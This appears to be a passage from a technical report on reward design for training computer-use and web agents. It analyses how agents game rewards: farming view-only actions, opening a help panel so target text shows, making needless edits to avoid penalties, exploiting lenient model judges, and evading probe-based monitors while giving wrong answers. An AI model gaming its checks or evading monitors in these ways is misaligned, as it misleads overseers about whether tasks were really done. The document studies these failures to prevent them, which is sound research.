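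The third problem is that state-changing actions carry no penalty. Suppose that saving the address form takes the agent straight to the order page, while reaching that page through the menus takes three view-only actions. The agent can then avoid penalties by saving an unnecessary change. *Lean4AgenticRL*'s last rule has a similar loophole: an agent could create an empty file between two runs of the same test so that the second no longer counted as a useless repeat. The paper reports almost no reward hacking of the kinds its rules cover and describes no case of this evasion, but a needless edit to a user's account does more harm than a needless scroll.

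One reply is to penalise every action equally, as MobileGUI-RL in effect does for successful runs. The agent then gains nothing by replacing one scroll with one edit, though it still gains by replacing three scrolls with one edit. A stronger reply is the closed-world rule, which gives no credit to a run that makes unwanted changes to the stored data.

### Free allowances and charges for repeats

Allowing some view-only actions without a penalty protects ordinary reading. If the first six are exempt, the honest run on order 1043 keeps its full 0.6. The designer could base the allowance on successful runs by people and make it larger for reading tasks. *Lean4AgenticRL* has a small allowance of this kind, since its first rule starts at the third identical command in a row.

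The other reply is to penalise the agent only when it returns to a display it has already seen and the stored data have not changed in between. The penalty can then be much larger, because a run that keeps moving forward never incurs it. The table compares these designs with a flat penalty and with signed differences, which use potential-based shaping with γ = 1 but keep the final potential. In the farming run, the agent opens the panel five times in 11 actions, and eight of those actions return to an earlier display.

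| Design | Opens the panel once | Farms the panel | Cancels the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cost of 0.05 | 0.45 | 2.45 | 0.30 |
| Six free actions, then 0.05 each | 0.60 | 2.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 for each repeat | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Signed differences, no cost | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Penalising repeats and taking signed differences both remove the gain from farming without reducing the honest run's score. In all four designs, though, opening the panel once earns at least as much as cancelling the order, and only a better test of the result can change that.

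A penalty for repeated views can also punish legitimate actions. An agent comparing two products has to return to the list after viewing the first, and the list looks the same each time. A designer could allow a few returns without penalty, or exempt the "back" button when the agent opens a new page next.

### Penalising the hack itself

A designer could follow the Qwen Team's approach and penalise only suspected gaming, rather than all view-only actions. For order 1043, the trainer might penalise a view-only action only if it raised the score. The agent could then do ordinary scrolling and checking without penalty, but the result would depend on how reliably the detector kept working during training.

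In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this with a language model of 4 billion parameters. In their main environment, the model writes code and can cheat by replacing the function that runs the tests. The detector is either a model judge or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained each set-up with ten different random seeds.

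With an ordinary penalty, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. Light penalties and detectors that rarely fired failed because cheating still increased the model's total reward. Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more, but they also made the detector a larger part of the reward, so training rewarded evading it more strongly. When the penalty was twice the reward for correct code and grew with the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers while evading the probe.

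The detector's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its success. Wong and colleagues simulated a detector that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. It did at least as well as real detectors with similar or higher accuracy, since the model could not learn a pattern in the errors. The arithmetic also favoured honest work. Cheating earned 3.5, of which 3.0 was for apparently correct code and 0.5 for code that compiled. With a penalty of 3.0 and an honest success rate of about 35%:

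cheating = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.80

honest work = 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

A detector for view-only actions makes systematic errors. If it counts opening a message as state-changing because the message is then marked as read, it will do so every time, and an agent can learn to exploit the error. Random errors would be less of a problem, even if they were more frequent.

The researchers also tried dropping flagged runs from training instead of penalising them. When probes flagged the runs, this stopped the model from shifting its internal activations to avoid detection, although some runs still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Dropping runs flagged by model judges brought no benefit.

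Order 1043 shows the difference. Suppose the detector flags the gaming run in the group with one gaming run, one honest run and two that do nothing. A penalty of 1 lowers the gaming run's score from 0.6 to −0.4. Its advantage becomes −1.26, so training pushes the agent away from opening the panel, and perhaps towards a variant that the detector misses. If the trainer drops the run instead, the other three have scores of 0.6, 0 and 0, and the honest run gets an advantage of +1.41. Training then pushes the agent neither towards the gaming run nor away from it. A false alarm also does less damage, because the trainer loses one good example but does not train against it.

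Making the honest task easier helped too. Without any detector, all runs on hard coding problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% on the easiest set. The researchers suggest that frequent honest successes gave the model another way to earn reward. In two other settings, medical advice and short biographies, they then combined easier problems and more sensitive detectors with either stronger judges or dropped runs. The improved judge brought reward hacking down to about its level before training in both settings. The improved probe did the same for medical advice but made little difference for biographies.

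## Does training teach agents to fool model judges?

Researchers usually test a model judge on runs from agents that never trained against it. They disagree about whether a judge that is accurate on those runs stays accurate once an agent trains on its verdicts.

A judge's error rate can rise even if the judge itself doesn't change. Suppose it approves 10% of ordinary failures, but 95% of runs in which the agent scrolls until the order line is off the screen and then claims success. Before training, 20% of the agent's runs succeed, 79% fail in ordinary ways and 1% use this trick:

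false positive rate = (0.79 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.95) / 0.80 = 11%

Suppose training then shifts the mix to 30% successes, 30% ordinary failures and 40% tricks:

false positive rate = (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.95) / 0.70 = 59%

A test set collected before training would contain about one such trick per 100 runs, so the test could easily miss the problem.

*LiteGUI* (2026) uses a model judge to score an agent's planning during training. The judge's scores matched human scores exactly on 90.0% of a held-out set, but the paper warns that this agreement does not rule out reward hacking during training. Hu and colleagues call the robustness of judges under sustained training an open challenge. They describe one response, WebRL, which keeps training its reward model on the agent's latest runs.

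### UI-TARS-2 and its imperfect judge

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) offers reassuring evidence. The company trained UI-TARS-2, a large interface agent, with two model judges. For search questions with known answers, GPT-4o compared the agent's answer with the correct one. For open-ended tasks on 690 websites, the researchers used UI-TARS-2 itself, after extra training as a judge. This judge read the text of the whole run and the last five screenshots.

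Rewards rose steadily during training, and the researchers found no substantial signs of reward hacking on manual inspection. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld. Scripts score both benchmarks, so the agent couldn't have made these gains by misleading a model judge. The researchers suggest that judging agents is easier than judging general text because completing a task is more concrete.

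They also tested UI-TARS-2 as a judge on 300 human-labelled runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.8. They call its false positive rate "relatively high" but give no figure. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, an F1 score of 83.8 means precision was at least 72%, so at most 28% of the judge's approvals were wrong. A single test on a fixed set cannot show whether that share grew during training.

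The researchers think such a judge still worked because a failed run can contain many correct steps. When the judge wrongly approves the run, those steps earn reward along with the wrong ones, and the researchers believe the benefit outweighs the harm.

Early in training, a judge's wrong approvals may still reinforce useful behavior. Suppose an agent makes four attempts to cancel order 1043. The first succeeds, the second stops at the "Are you sure?" box, and the other two never find the order. If the judge wrongly approves the second attempt along with the first, the GRPO advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then reinforces finding the order and clicking "Cancel order", which the agent needs to learn.

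Later, all four attempts may reach the box, with two confirming and two stopping. If the judge approves all four, every advantage is zero and the agent has no incentive to confirm. UI-TARS-2 used a different training algorithm, but its judge would also have scored all four equally. The explanation therefore becomes weaker as the agent improves, and the researchers did not test it separately.

### Human checks on CUAJudge

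*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checked whether its judge, CUAJudge, became less accurate as training went on. CUAJudge extends WebJudge from websites to desktop software. It adds a comparison of the environment's initial and final states, and it must cite screenshots and actions as evidence for each key point.

The researchers trained agents with 7 and 8 billion parameters on six desktop applications, in up to three rounds of 75 steps. For each round, GPT-5 wrote 256 tasks per application, and from the second round it matched their difficulty to the agent's current ability. People then labelled 288 training runs, 96 from each round:

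| Round | Precision | Recall | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

Xue and colleagues take the results as a sign that CUAJudge has no shortcuts for an agent to exploit. If a trick had spread through the training runs, precision should have kept falling, but it recovered in the third round. However, each round includes only 16 runs per application, so a trick that worked in one application could have little effect on the overall figures.

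### Two pass rates for every training run

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, tested the same judge with a more sensitive method and got a less reassuring result. They trained agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, the presentation program Impress and the operating system. They checked whether every training run passed under both the reward the agent was learning from and OSWorld's rules. If the agent learns behaviour that the judge accepts and the rules reject, the judge's pass rate rises faster than the rules' pass rate.

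The table shows changes over 75 training steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, an agent with 8 billion parameters. All figures are in percentage points and averaged over the three applications. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rules' pass rate.

| Reward | Rise in judge's pass rate | Rise in rules' pass rate | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
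| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge's result is the most worrying. At the start of training, it passed fewer runs than the rules did, so a designer would have had no reason to think it lenient. By the end, it passed far more than the rules did. Its pass rate rose by 30.1 points, but the rules did not confirm 25.0 of those points (83%).

The gap is the difference between two kinds of disagreement:

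gap = share of runs that only the judge passes − share that only the rules pass

At the end, at least 17.7% of all runs must therefore have passed CUAJudge but failed the rules. OS-Themis could also have made false approvals, because a larger number of false rejections would still produce its negative gap. A gap can also grow without any hacking if the agent learns to leave its results where the judge can see them, which makes false rejections rarer.

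The analysis counts verdicts but does not describe what the agents did to get them, so it cannot show whether an agent learned to trick the judge or its failures came to look more like successes.

### How SeekJudge reads a run

Wan and colleagues designed SeekJudge to avoid a weakness they found in judges that read many screenshots at once. They ran CUAJudge on a small model and always included the decisive screenshot. When they added other screenshots from the same run, precision fell from 56% to 45%, while recall rose slightly. Meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the extra content seems to have made the judge more likely to approve.

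This weakness might give an agent a reason to take view-only actions, since each scroll adds another screenshot. Nobody has shown that an agent learned to do this.

SeekJudge divides the work among four roles, all played by one model with 9 billion parameters:

1. The Condense agent compares the screenshots before and after each action and describes the change in a few lines.
2. The Ground agent identifies what each click landed on.
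3. The Seek agent reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks one screenshot and writes a question about it.
4. The Analyze agent answers that question from that screenshot alone.

The Seek agent can repeat this for up to eight rounds. It then scores the run on seven scales, such as progress towards the goal and the reliability of the evidence for success, and puts each step into one of nine classes. A small statistical model turns the seven scores into a single run score. For training, the reward is:

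reward = run score + 2 × average step score

A step that completes part of the task scores +0.15. A false claim of completion scores −0.15, and a pointless repeat scores −0.05. An agent cannot raise its score simply by taking more steps, because the formula averages the step scores.

SeekJudge had an advantage in the comparison. Before training, the researchers fitted the statistical model to about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents on tasks from the same three domains, using OSWorld's rules as labels. SeekJudge therefore started with some information about what the rules accept, while CUAJudge and OS-Themis had none. In a test with another agent on Impress, SeekJudge without this fitting still trained a better agent than the rules did, but the researchers do not give a gap for that version.

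### Why a strict judge can have a small gap

The gap grew least for OS-Themis, by 2.9 points, but OS-Themis did not produce the best agent. The table shows how often the trained Qwen3-VL-8B agents succeeded on held-out test tasks, according to OSWorld's rules.

| Reward used in training | Test success |
|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 31.6% |
| OSWorld's rules | 30.2% |
| OS-Themis | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 25.1% |

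*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge built to be strict. A Selector picks out the milestones a run must reach, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A Verifier checks each one against the screenshots before and after it. A Reviewer looks for missing milestones and weak evidence, and may send the case back for another check. Finally, a Judge reads the whole exchange and returns 1 or 0.

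The researchers tried one Reviewer that offered suggestions and another that looked for faults. They chose the fault-finder, although it rejected more successes. When a large model filled all four roles, adding this Reviewer raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% but lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%.

Li and colleagues justify the choice with a simple model of training. Let p be the share of runs that succeed, ρ the judge's recall and α its false positive rate. The average reward is then:

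average reward = pρ + (1 − p)α = α + (ρ − α)p

Training pushes the agent's success rate p upwards with a strength proportional to ρ − α, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. Accepting lower recall therefore helps if the false positive rate falls by more. But if recall falls too far, the agent rarely gets credit for its successes.

Suppose 20% of an agent's attempts at a task succeed. A strict judge approves 60% of the successful attempts (ρ = 0.6) and 5% of the failed ones (α = 0.05), while a lenient judge approves 90% and 20% (ρ = 0.9, α = 0.2). About 75% of the strict judge's approvals are correct, compared with 53% of the lenient judge's. But the strict judge approves only 16% of all attempts, so about a quarter of groups of eight contain no approved attempt, and the agent learns nothing from them. The lenient judge approves 34% of attempts, which leaves only about 4% of groups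 without an approval.

This could explain the result for OS-Themis. Its pass rate rose by only 7.9 points, so the gap had little room to grow. The rules failed to confirm 37% of that rise, slightly worse than the 31% for SeekJudge. In Li and colleagues' own tests, OS-Themis had a recall of only 69.4% when it ran on a model with 8 billion parameters.

The simple model treats α as fixed, but whether it stays fixed is the point in dispute. Because the model has only one kind of failed run, it cannot represent an agent discovering failures that the judge approves more often than real successes. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues warn of this risk, which they call "semantic reward hacking", in which an agent finds screens or actions that exploit gaps in the judge's reasoning.

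OS-Themis reports better training results for its judge than the SeekJudge comparison does. On AndroidWorld, training with OS-Themis raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 47.6% to 54.7%, while training with ZeroGUI's judge raised it to 51.7%. OS-Themis ran on a 235-billion-parameter model in this test, but the agent still reached 53.4% when the judge ran on an 8-billion-parameter model. A strict judge can therefore be useful, even if it was not the best choice for OSWorld.

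### How much of the gap is the rules' fault

OSWorld's rules also make mistakes, so the gap does not measure hacking alone. Wan and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to judge about 1,000 runs from several benchmarks. Codex disagreed with the benchmarks' rules on 71 runs, and a person who did not know which verdict came from Codex sided with it on 48 of them. However, Codex is a much stronger judge than the ones in the training comparison, and no agent had trained against it.

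As the agent succeeds more often, the rules wrongly reject more of its runs, which widens the gap. Their mistakes would not affect the gap's growth if they wrongly rejected the same share of runs throughout training. Cui and colleagues' audit of OSWorld-Verified implies that the benchmark's scripts missed about 14% of one agent's successes. At that rate, if all the judges' new approvals were correct, the rules' mistakes would add about 4 points to CUAJudge's gap and 2 points to SeekJudge's.

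That could account for nearly half of SeekJudge's 4.2-point gap, but only about a sixth of CUAJudge's 25.0-point gap. The rules would have had to miss 83% of the new successes to explain all of CUAJudge's gap, so most of it probably came from wrong approvals.

The zero in the row for OSWorld's rules doesn't show that they are safe from hacking, because the same rules served as both the reward and the check, so the two could never disagree. Agents trained on the rules passed 56.2% of their training tasks on average, compared with 48.9% for agents trained on SeekJudge, but did slightly worse on the test tasks. They may have overfitted to the training tasks or exploited faults in the rules.

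### Whether the studies conflict

| | *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* | Xue and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of agent | 230 billion parameters, 23 billion active | 7 and 8 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tasks | Search questions, and tasks on 690 websites | 256 new tasks per round | 12 to 24 fixed tasks per application |
| Length of training | Several cycles | Three rounds of 75 steps | 75 steps |
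| How they looked for hacking | Manual inspection, 300 labelled runs | Human labels on 288 runs | OSWorld's rules on every run |

The results for UI-TARS-2 and CUAJudge are compatible, because they concern different judges and a manual inspection could miss wrong approvals that look like successes. UI-TARS-2 also trained on far more varied tasks, so a trick that worked on only one website would have earned little reward.

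The two results for CUAJudge are harder to reconcile, because both studies trained Qwen3-VL-8B and used Impress. If the rules passed half of the runs at the end of Wan and colleagues' training, CUAJudge passed about 68%, so the rules failed at least 26% of the runs it approved. In Xue and colleagues' third round, people rejected only 4% of the runs CUAJudge approved. The errors in the rules are probably too small to explain this difference.

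A more likely cause is how often the agent repeated each task. Wan and colleagues' settings imply about 200 attempts at each Impress task and 400 at each operating-system task, which gives an agent many chances to find a weakness in the judge. They also left out the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. Xue and colleagues replaced the tasks after every 75 steps, so a trick tied to one task would stop earning reward.

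One of Xue and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. When they kept training an agent on the first round's Impress tasks, its test success fell from 34.2% after 75 steps to 32.6% after 225. With new tasks in each round, it rose to 40.7%. They attribute the fall to overfitting but did not measure whether CUAJudge's errors had increased, so overfitting, judge errors or both could have caused it.

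Training can fail when a judge is lenient from the start, as a robotics experiment shows. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut, using a vision-language model to detect success. The reward from the model rose during training, but true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The model often signalled success too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the object.

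Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by using a few demonstrations to rewrite the judge's instructions before training. On clips from a related task, this cut false positives from 26.1% to 0, but also cut true positives from 100% to 68.8%. Agents trained with the rewritten instructions generally did better. The result supports using a strict judge, but it does not show that training makes an accurate judge unreliable, because the original judge was already inaccurate.

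### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would train identical agents on the same tasks with different rewards, and have people label a random sample of runs at regular intervals during training. The labellers should see the stored data as well as the screenshots, but not the judge's verdict or what stage of training each run came from. This would measure the judge's false positive rate without relying on the rules.

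The experiment also needs a control, because an agent's failures may become harder to spot as it improves, even if it never learns to exploit the judge. The researchers should therefore also run CUAJudge on an agent trained on OSWorld's rules. If CUAJudge's false positive rate rises equally for both agents, the likely cause is that later failures are harder to judge. If it rises mainly for the agent trained on CUAJudge, that agent has learned to exploit the judge.

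The samples would have to be larger than the 96 runs per round in Xue and colleagues' study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 15%, the researchers would need about 140 failed runs at each point. They should also repeat the training both with a few fixed tasks and with a changing supply of new ones, and continue well beyond 75 steps, to test whether new tasks prevent the problem or only delay it.

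## Which check should decide when they disagree?

A reward that combines several checks needs a rule for when they disagree. One rule multiplies each check's score by a weight and adds the results. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) trains an interface agent with weights of 0.6 for accuracy, 0.3 for its use of tools and 0.1 for the format of its output. The other rule makes one check a condition, so a run that fails it earns nothing. *Learning What to Change* (2026) does this for agents that manage a student's workspace. If an agent corrupts protected data, the reward is zero and the trainer skips the model judge, so a fluent answer cannot make up for the damage.

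Weighting the checks gives an agent partial credit, which helps when it rarely completes the whole task. But the agent may earn credit for the easy parts and never do the rest.

### Five runs, scored by each rule

Suppose a designer applies five signals to order 1043:

- **Similarity:** the share of the five target words in the page's innerText.
- **Request:** 1 if the browser sent the expected cancellation and the shop answered with status 302.
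- **Stored data:** 1 if the data before and after the run differ only as the cancellation requires.
- **Visible text:** 1 if a user could see all five target words.
- **Penalty:** −0.05 for each view-only action.

The weighted sum gives each of the four checks a weight of 0.25 and adds the penalty. With the condition, the reward is the same sum if the stored-data check passes, and 0 otherwise.

In the fourth run, the shop redirects the browser to a page with the message "Order 1043 cannot be cancelled". The fifth run has a different task, in which the user asks when the order will arrive. The agent scrolls eight times and reports the right day. The designer has changed the target text to the line with the delivery date, but the request and stored-data checks still test for a cancellation.

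| Run | Similarity | Request | Stored data | Visible text | Penalty | Weighted sum | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels 1043 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Opens the help panel | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Cancels 1044 by mistake | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Shop refuses to cancel 1043 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Finds the delivery date | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |

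Only the stored-data check gives the right result for all four cancellation runs by itself. The request check wrongly passes the run with the refusal, the visible-text check wrongly passes the run with the open panel, and the penalty deducts twice as much from the honest run as from the run that uses the trick.

Training on the weighted sum can still reinforce the trick, even though the sum ranks the honest cancellation first. Opening the panel scores 0.35, while doing nothing scores 0.10 because the starting page already contains two of the words. The refused cancellation scores no more than doing nothing only because the agent took six view-only actions to reach the form. With two such actions, it would score 0.30.

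Both rules fail on the delivery date. The condition gives no reward for a correct answer. The sum gives 0.10 for a correct answer but 0.25 to an agent that does nothing, because innerText includes the date further down the page. Changing the weights would not fix this, since two of the checks test for the wrong result.

### Why a smaller weight is not enough

A designer might keep the sum but give little weight to the signals that an agent can fake. Suppose visible text has weight w and stored data has weight 1 − w. Opening the panel then earns w every time, while an honest attempt earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or p on average. Opening the panel therefore earns more whenever w is greater than p. If w is 0.1, this is true for every agent that succeeds less than 10% of the time. If the reward instead requires the stored data check to pass, opening the panel earns 0, and an honest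 attempt earns more on average at any success rate above zero.

GRPO makes the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If none of a group's eight attempts succeeds and only one opens a panel, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 whether w is 0.1 or 0.001. If an agent succeeds 3% of the time, about 78% of groups of eight contain no success.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about standardisation and tests it on language models that solve maths problems. The main reward was for a correct answer. The extra reward was either for a response under 200 tokens or for a negative final answer. Rewarding negative answers imitates a faulty checker, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives the share of held-out problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

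| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Correctness as a condition | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

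With equal weights and the brevity reward, both models ended up giving only a guess of about nine tokens. The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in one of four cases, and a designer could not have predicted that success from anything about the case.

The "both required" row matters for anyone tempted to demand that every check pass. Under that rule, a long correct answer scores 0, just like a wrong one, so the model has no reason to work through the problem. The last row pays for any correct answer and pays more if it is also short. For order 1043, the equivalent reward would be:

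reward = stored data × (1 + visible text) / 2

A cancellation earns 1 if the user can see it on the page and 0.5 if the page does not yet show it. Everything else earns 0.

Li and colleagues choose the condition by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that an exploitable reward pulls the model towards behaviour it almost never showed before. This method picked correctness in every setting they tested, though they concede that a small shift does not prove that a reward matches what the designer wants. For order 1043, the designer can pick the record without this test, because the user asked for the record to change.

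These experiments used text models and artificial extra rewards, but other work supports the same conclusion. In *H²R* (2026), a maths model earned credit for its reasoning only if the answer was right, and it scored 45.7%. Without that condition it scored 39.1%, and 34.2% of wrong responses got high marks for reasoning. *ParaAgent* (2026) trained agents that call software tools, and removing the outcome condition caused the largest fall on one of two benchmarks. *OpenReward* (2025) trained a judge that uses tools. When the reward gave credit for choosing the right tool even if the verdict was wrong, the judge learned to exploit it. *What Broke & Why* recommends adding a correctness condition once an agent starts to hack a reward with several parts.

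### What a condition costs

Requiring a check to pass before giving a reward makes rewards rarer. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) shows that this can matter for interface agents. Its reward includes credit for progress in failed runs, and removing that credit lowered performance more than any other change the researchers tried. Adding the same kind of credit to successful runs also lowered performance.

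This seems to contradict *H²R*, where credit for wrong answers did harm. The difference is probably that a maths model can write plausible reasoning without getting closer to the answer, whereas an agent usually has to complete part of the task to reach a milestone. A designer can therefore reward progress in a failed run if the agent could hardly have made that progress without getting closer to the goal. For example, the agent could get credit for opening the cancellation form, if it can earn that credit only once, but not for showing the word "cancelled".

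Some checks also work better as conditions than others. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that when a result is either 0 or 1, multiplying the other rewards by it is the same as making it a condition. With graded scores, the two differ. In the paper's experiments, hard thresholds gave lower task rewards than multiplication and made responses too short. A database check can therefore serve as a strict condition, but an agent that a judge scores at 0.79 should probably still get some reward, even if the threshold is 0.80.

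### The arithmetic of requiring several checks

Suppose check A wrongly passes 20% of failed runs and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones, while check B wrongly passes 10% and rejects 5%. If their errors are independent, requiring both gives:

false positives = 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

false negatives = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145

If 10% of attempts succeed, 83% of the runs that pass both checks are real successes, compared with 51% for B alone. But using both checks denies the agent credit for nearly three times as many successes as using B alone. In OS-Themis's simple model of training, how strongly training favours success depends on the judge's recall minus its false positive rate. That difference is 0.835 for both checks together and 0.85 for B alone, so adding A would slightly slow learning. The argument for using both is that an agent can learn to repeat a false positive, and the simple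 model doesn't account for this.

Accepting a run that passes either check does the opposite, with 28% false positives and 0.5% false negatives.

The 2% figure assumes that the two checks fail independently, and training undermines that assumption. Even before training, the rate could be as high as 10%, if every failure that fools B also fools A. Once the reward requires passing both checks, the only failures rewarded are those that fool both, so training makes them more common and the original rates no longer predict how often they occur. Li and colleagues note a related weakness in groups of reward models, which share systematic errors and so reduce hacking without eliminating it.

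The checks should rely on different evidence. Two judges that read the same screenshots give less protection than one judge and a database query.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a verifier that gives each kind of evidence a different role. It splits a task into requirements and marks each one as met, unmet or unknown. The agent's claim can never establish that it met a requirement. When the verifier has access to the machine, stored data can confirm that a requirement was met, while the current screen can only support other evidence. The verifier passes a task if every mandatory requirement is marked as met, fails it if any is marked as unmet, and otherwise abstains.

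The table gives error rates on OSWorld, with abstentions counted as rejections. The fourth row is calculated from the first two, assuming their errors are independent.

| Verifier | Failed runs passed | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| Model-written check of the stored state | 25.9% | 21.9% |
| VeriCUA | 13.9% | 28.7% |
| Judge and state check both required | 7.2% | 41.4% |

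VeriCUA halved the judge's false positives and rejected only slightly more successes. On AndroidWorld, it did better than both the judge and the state check on both measures. Sun and colleagues treated the benchmarks' own scripts as correct, so errors in those scripts affect the figures. They also did not train an agent against the verifier.

### FullStack-Bench

*FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge's results change when credit also depends on stored data. Its benchmark, FullStack-Bench, tests websites that coding agents have written. Some of these sites accept a form and display a success message but save nothing. In 647 frontend tests, a model operates the site and returns "yes", "partial" or "no". A "yes" earns full credit and a "partial" earns half, but only if the database log for the session shows the changes that the model's actions should have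 caused. In 604 backend tests, a model sends requests directly to the site's server and judges the responses. The paper reports scores for both sets of tests with and without the database condition.

The table covers the six coding systems that used the larger of two language models.

| Coding system | Frontend, judge only | Frontend, with database condition | Backend, judge only | Backend, with database condition |
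|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullStack-Dev | 67.8% | 64.7% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4% | 56.0% | 67.2% | 39.6% |
| OpenHands | 45.1% | 40.4% | 64.9% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9% | 36.2% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| TDDev | 23.3% | 21.8% | 41.2% | 10.8% |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8% | 20.3% | 35.9% | 12.7% |

The paper reports scores, not the number of overturned verdicts, so the counts below are estimated from the scores. For WebGen-Agent, the condition lowered the frontend score by 5.4 points, or about 35 to 70 positive verdicts, depending on how many were partial. It lowered the backend score by 27.6 points, or about 167 of 406 positive verdicts.

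The large backend losses matter for request checks because the model judge read the server's actual responses and still approved many functions that lacked valid database activity. Lu and colleagues explain that these coding systems often used invented data in place of a working backend. A plausible server response is therefore weaker evidence than the database record.

Four student volunteers reviewed 200 results of each kind and found that the evidence supported 90.5% of the frontend results and 94.0% of the backend ones. The condition has errors of its own, because a model also decides whether the log is adequate. The faults here were in the websites, whereas someone training an interface agent would normally start with a working shop. The result shows how often a judge can be wrong about stored data, but not how often an agent would learn to exploit those errors.

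### Changing data, finding information and arranging the view

The right condition depends on what the user asked for and on what the designer can inspect.

| Task | Deciding check on the designer's own site | Deciding check on a live site | View-only actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change data ("Cancel order 1043") | Stored data before and after | The record as the customer sees it, or the final request if that is unavailable | Penalise only repeats |
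| Find information ("When will it arrive?") | The answer against the known value, with the data unchanged | A judge that compares the answer with the screenshots | No penalty, or a generous free allowance |
| Arrange the view ("Show my oldest orders first") | The screen at the end, with the data unchanged | The screen at the end | No penalty |

When a task changes data, the record should take precedence over the other checks. This applies both when the shop refused the expected request and when the agent took a route that never sent it.

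When the user wants a particular view, the usual safeguards discourage the correct actions. Suppose the user says, "Sort my orders with the oldest first, and leave the refund help open." Opening the panel was the trick in the cancellation task, but here the user asked for it. If the browser sorts the list itself, a correct run sends no request and changes no record, so a check that requires either would give it a reward of 0. A penalty of 0.05 per click would then lower the reward for a three-click run to −0.15, and the agent would learn to do nothing.

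The reward should instead check that the dates in the visible rows ascend and that the help text passes the visibility test. It should run both checks once, at the end, so that the agent gains nothing by closing and reopening the panel. Comparing the stored data still helps catch unwanted changes, but the designer may have to exclude the sort order, which some sites save as a preference.

Many instructions mix these types, such as "Cancel order 1043 and leave the confirmation on the screen". The reward function should use the record to determine whether the agent cancelled the order and the screen to determine whether the confirmation is visible. It can reasonably require both because the user asked for both.

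### Own site or live site

Designers who want to check stored data can build their own sites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) does this with synthetic versions of websites. For each task, a language model writes a program that simulates the task to confirm it is possible, then supplies the conditions for a fixed check of the final state.

On a live site, a judge often has to decide. *OpenWebRL* (2026) gives a web agent a positive reward only if its output has the right format and a judge approves the run. The format condition prevents unusable actions but adds no evidence about the result. A typical training run requires 43,200 calls to the judge, costing about $546.

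ClawBench gives its judge much more evidence, including a video, the network traffic, the blocked final request and a person's run of the same task. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with people on 93.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. According to the published pass rates, the judge passed 51 of Claude's 153 runs and people passed 53. Both passed 47 of the same runs. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and people passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they had no passes in common. A judge can therefore be accurate for one agent and wrong about every success of another, even with the same kinds of evidence.

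### Using disagreement to repair the reward

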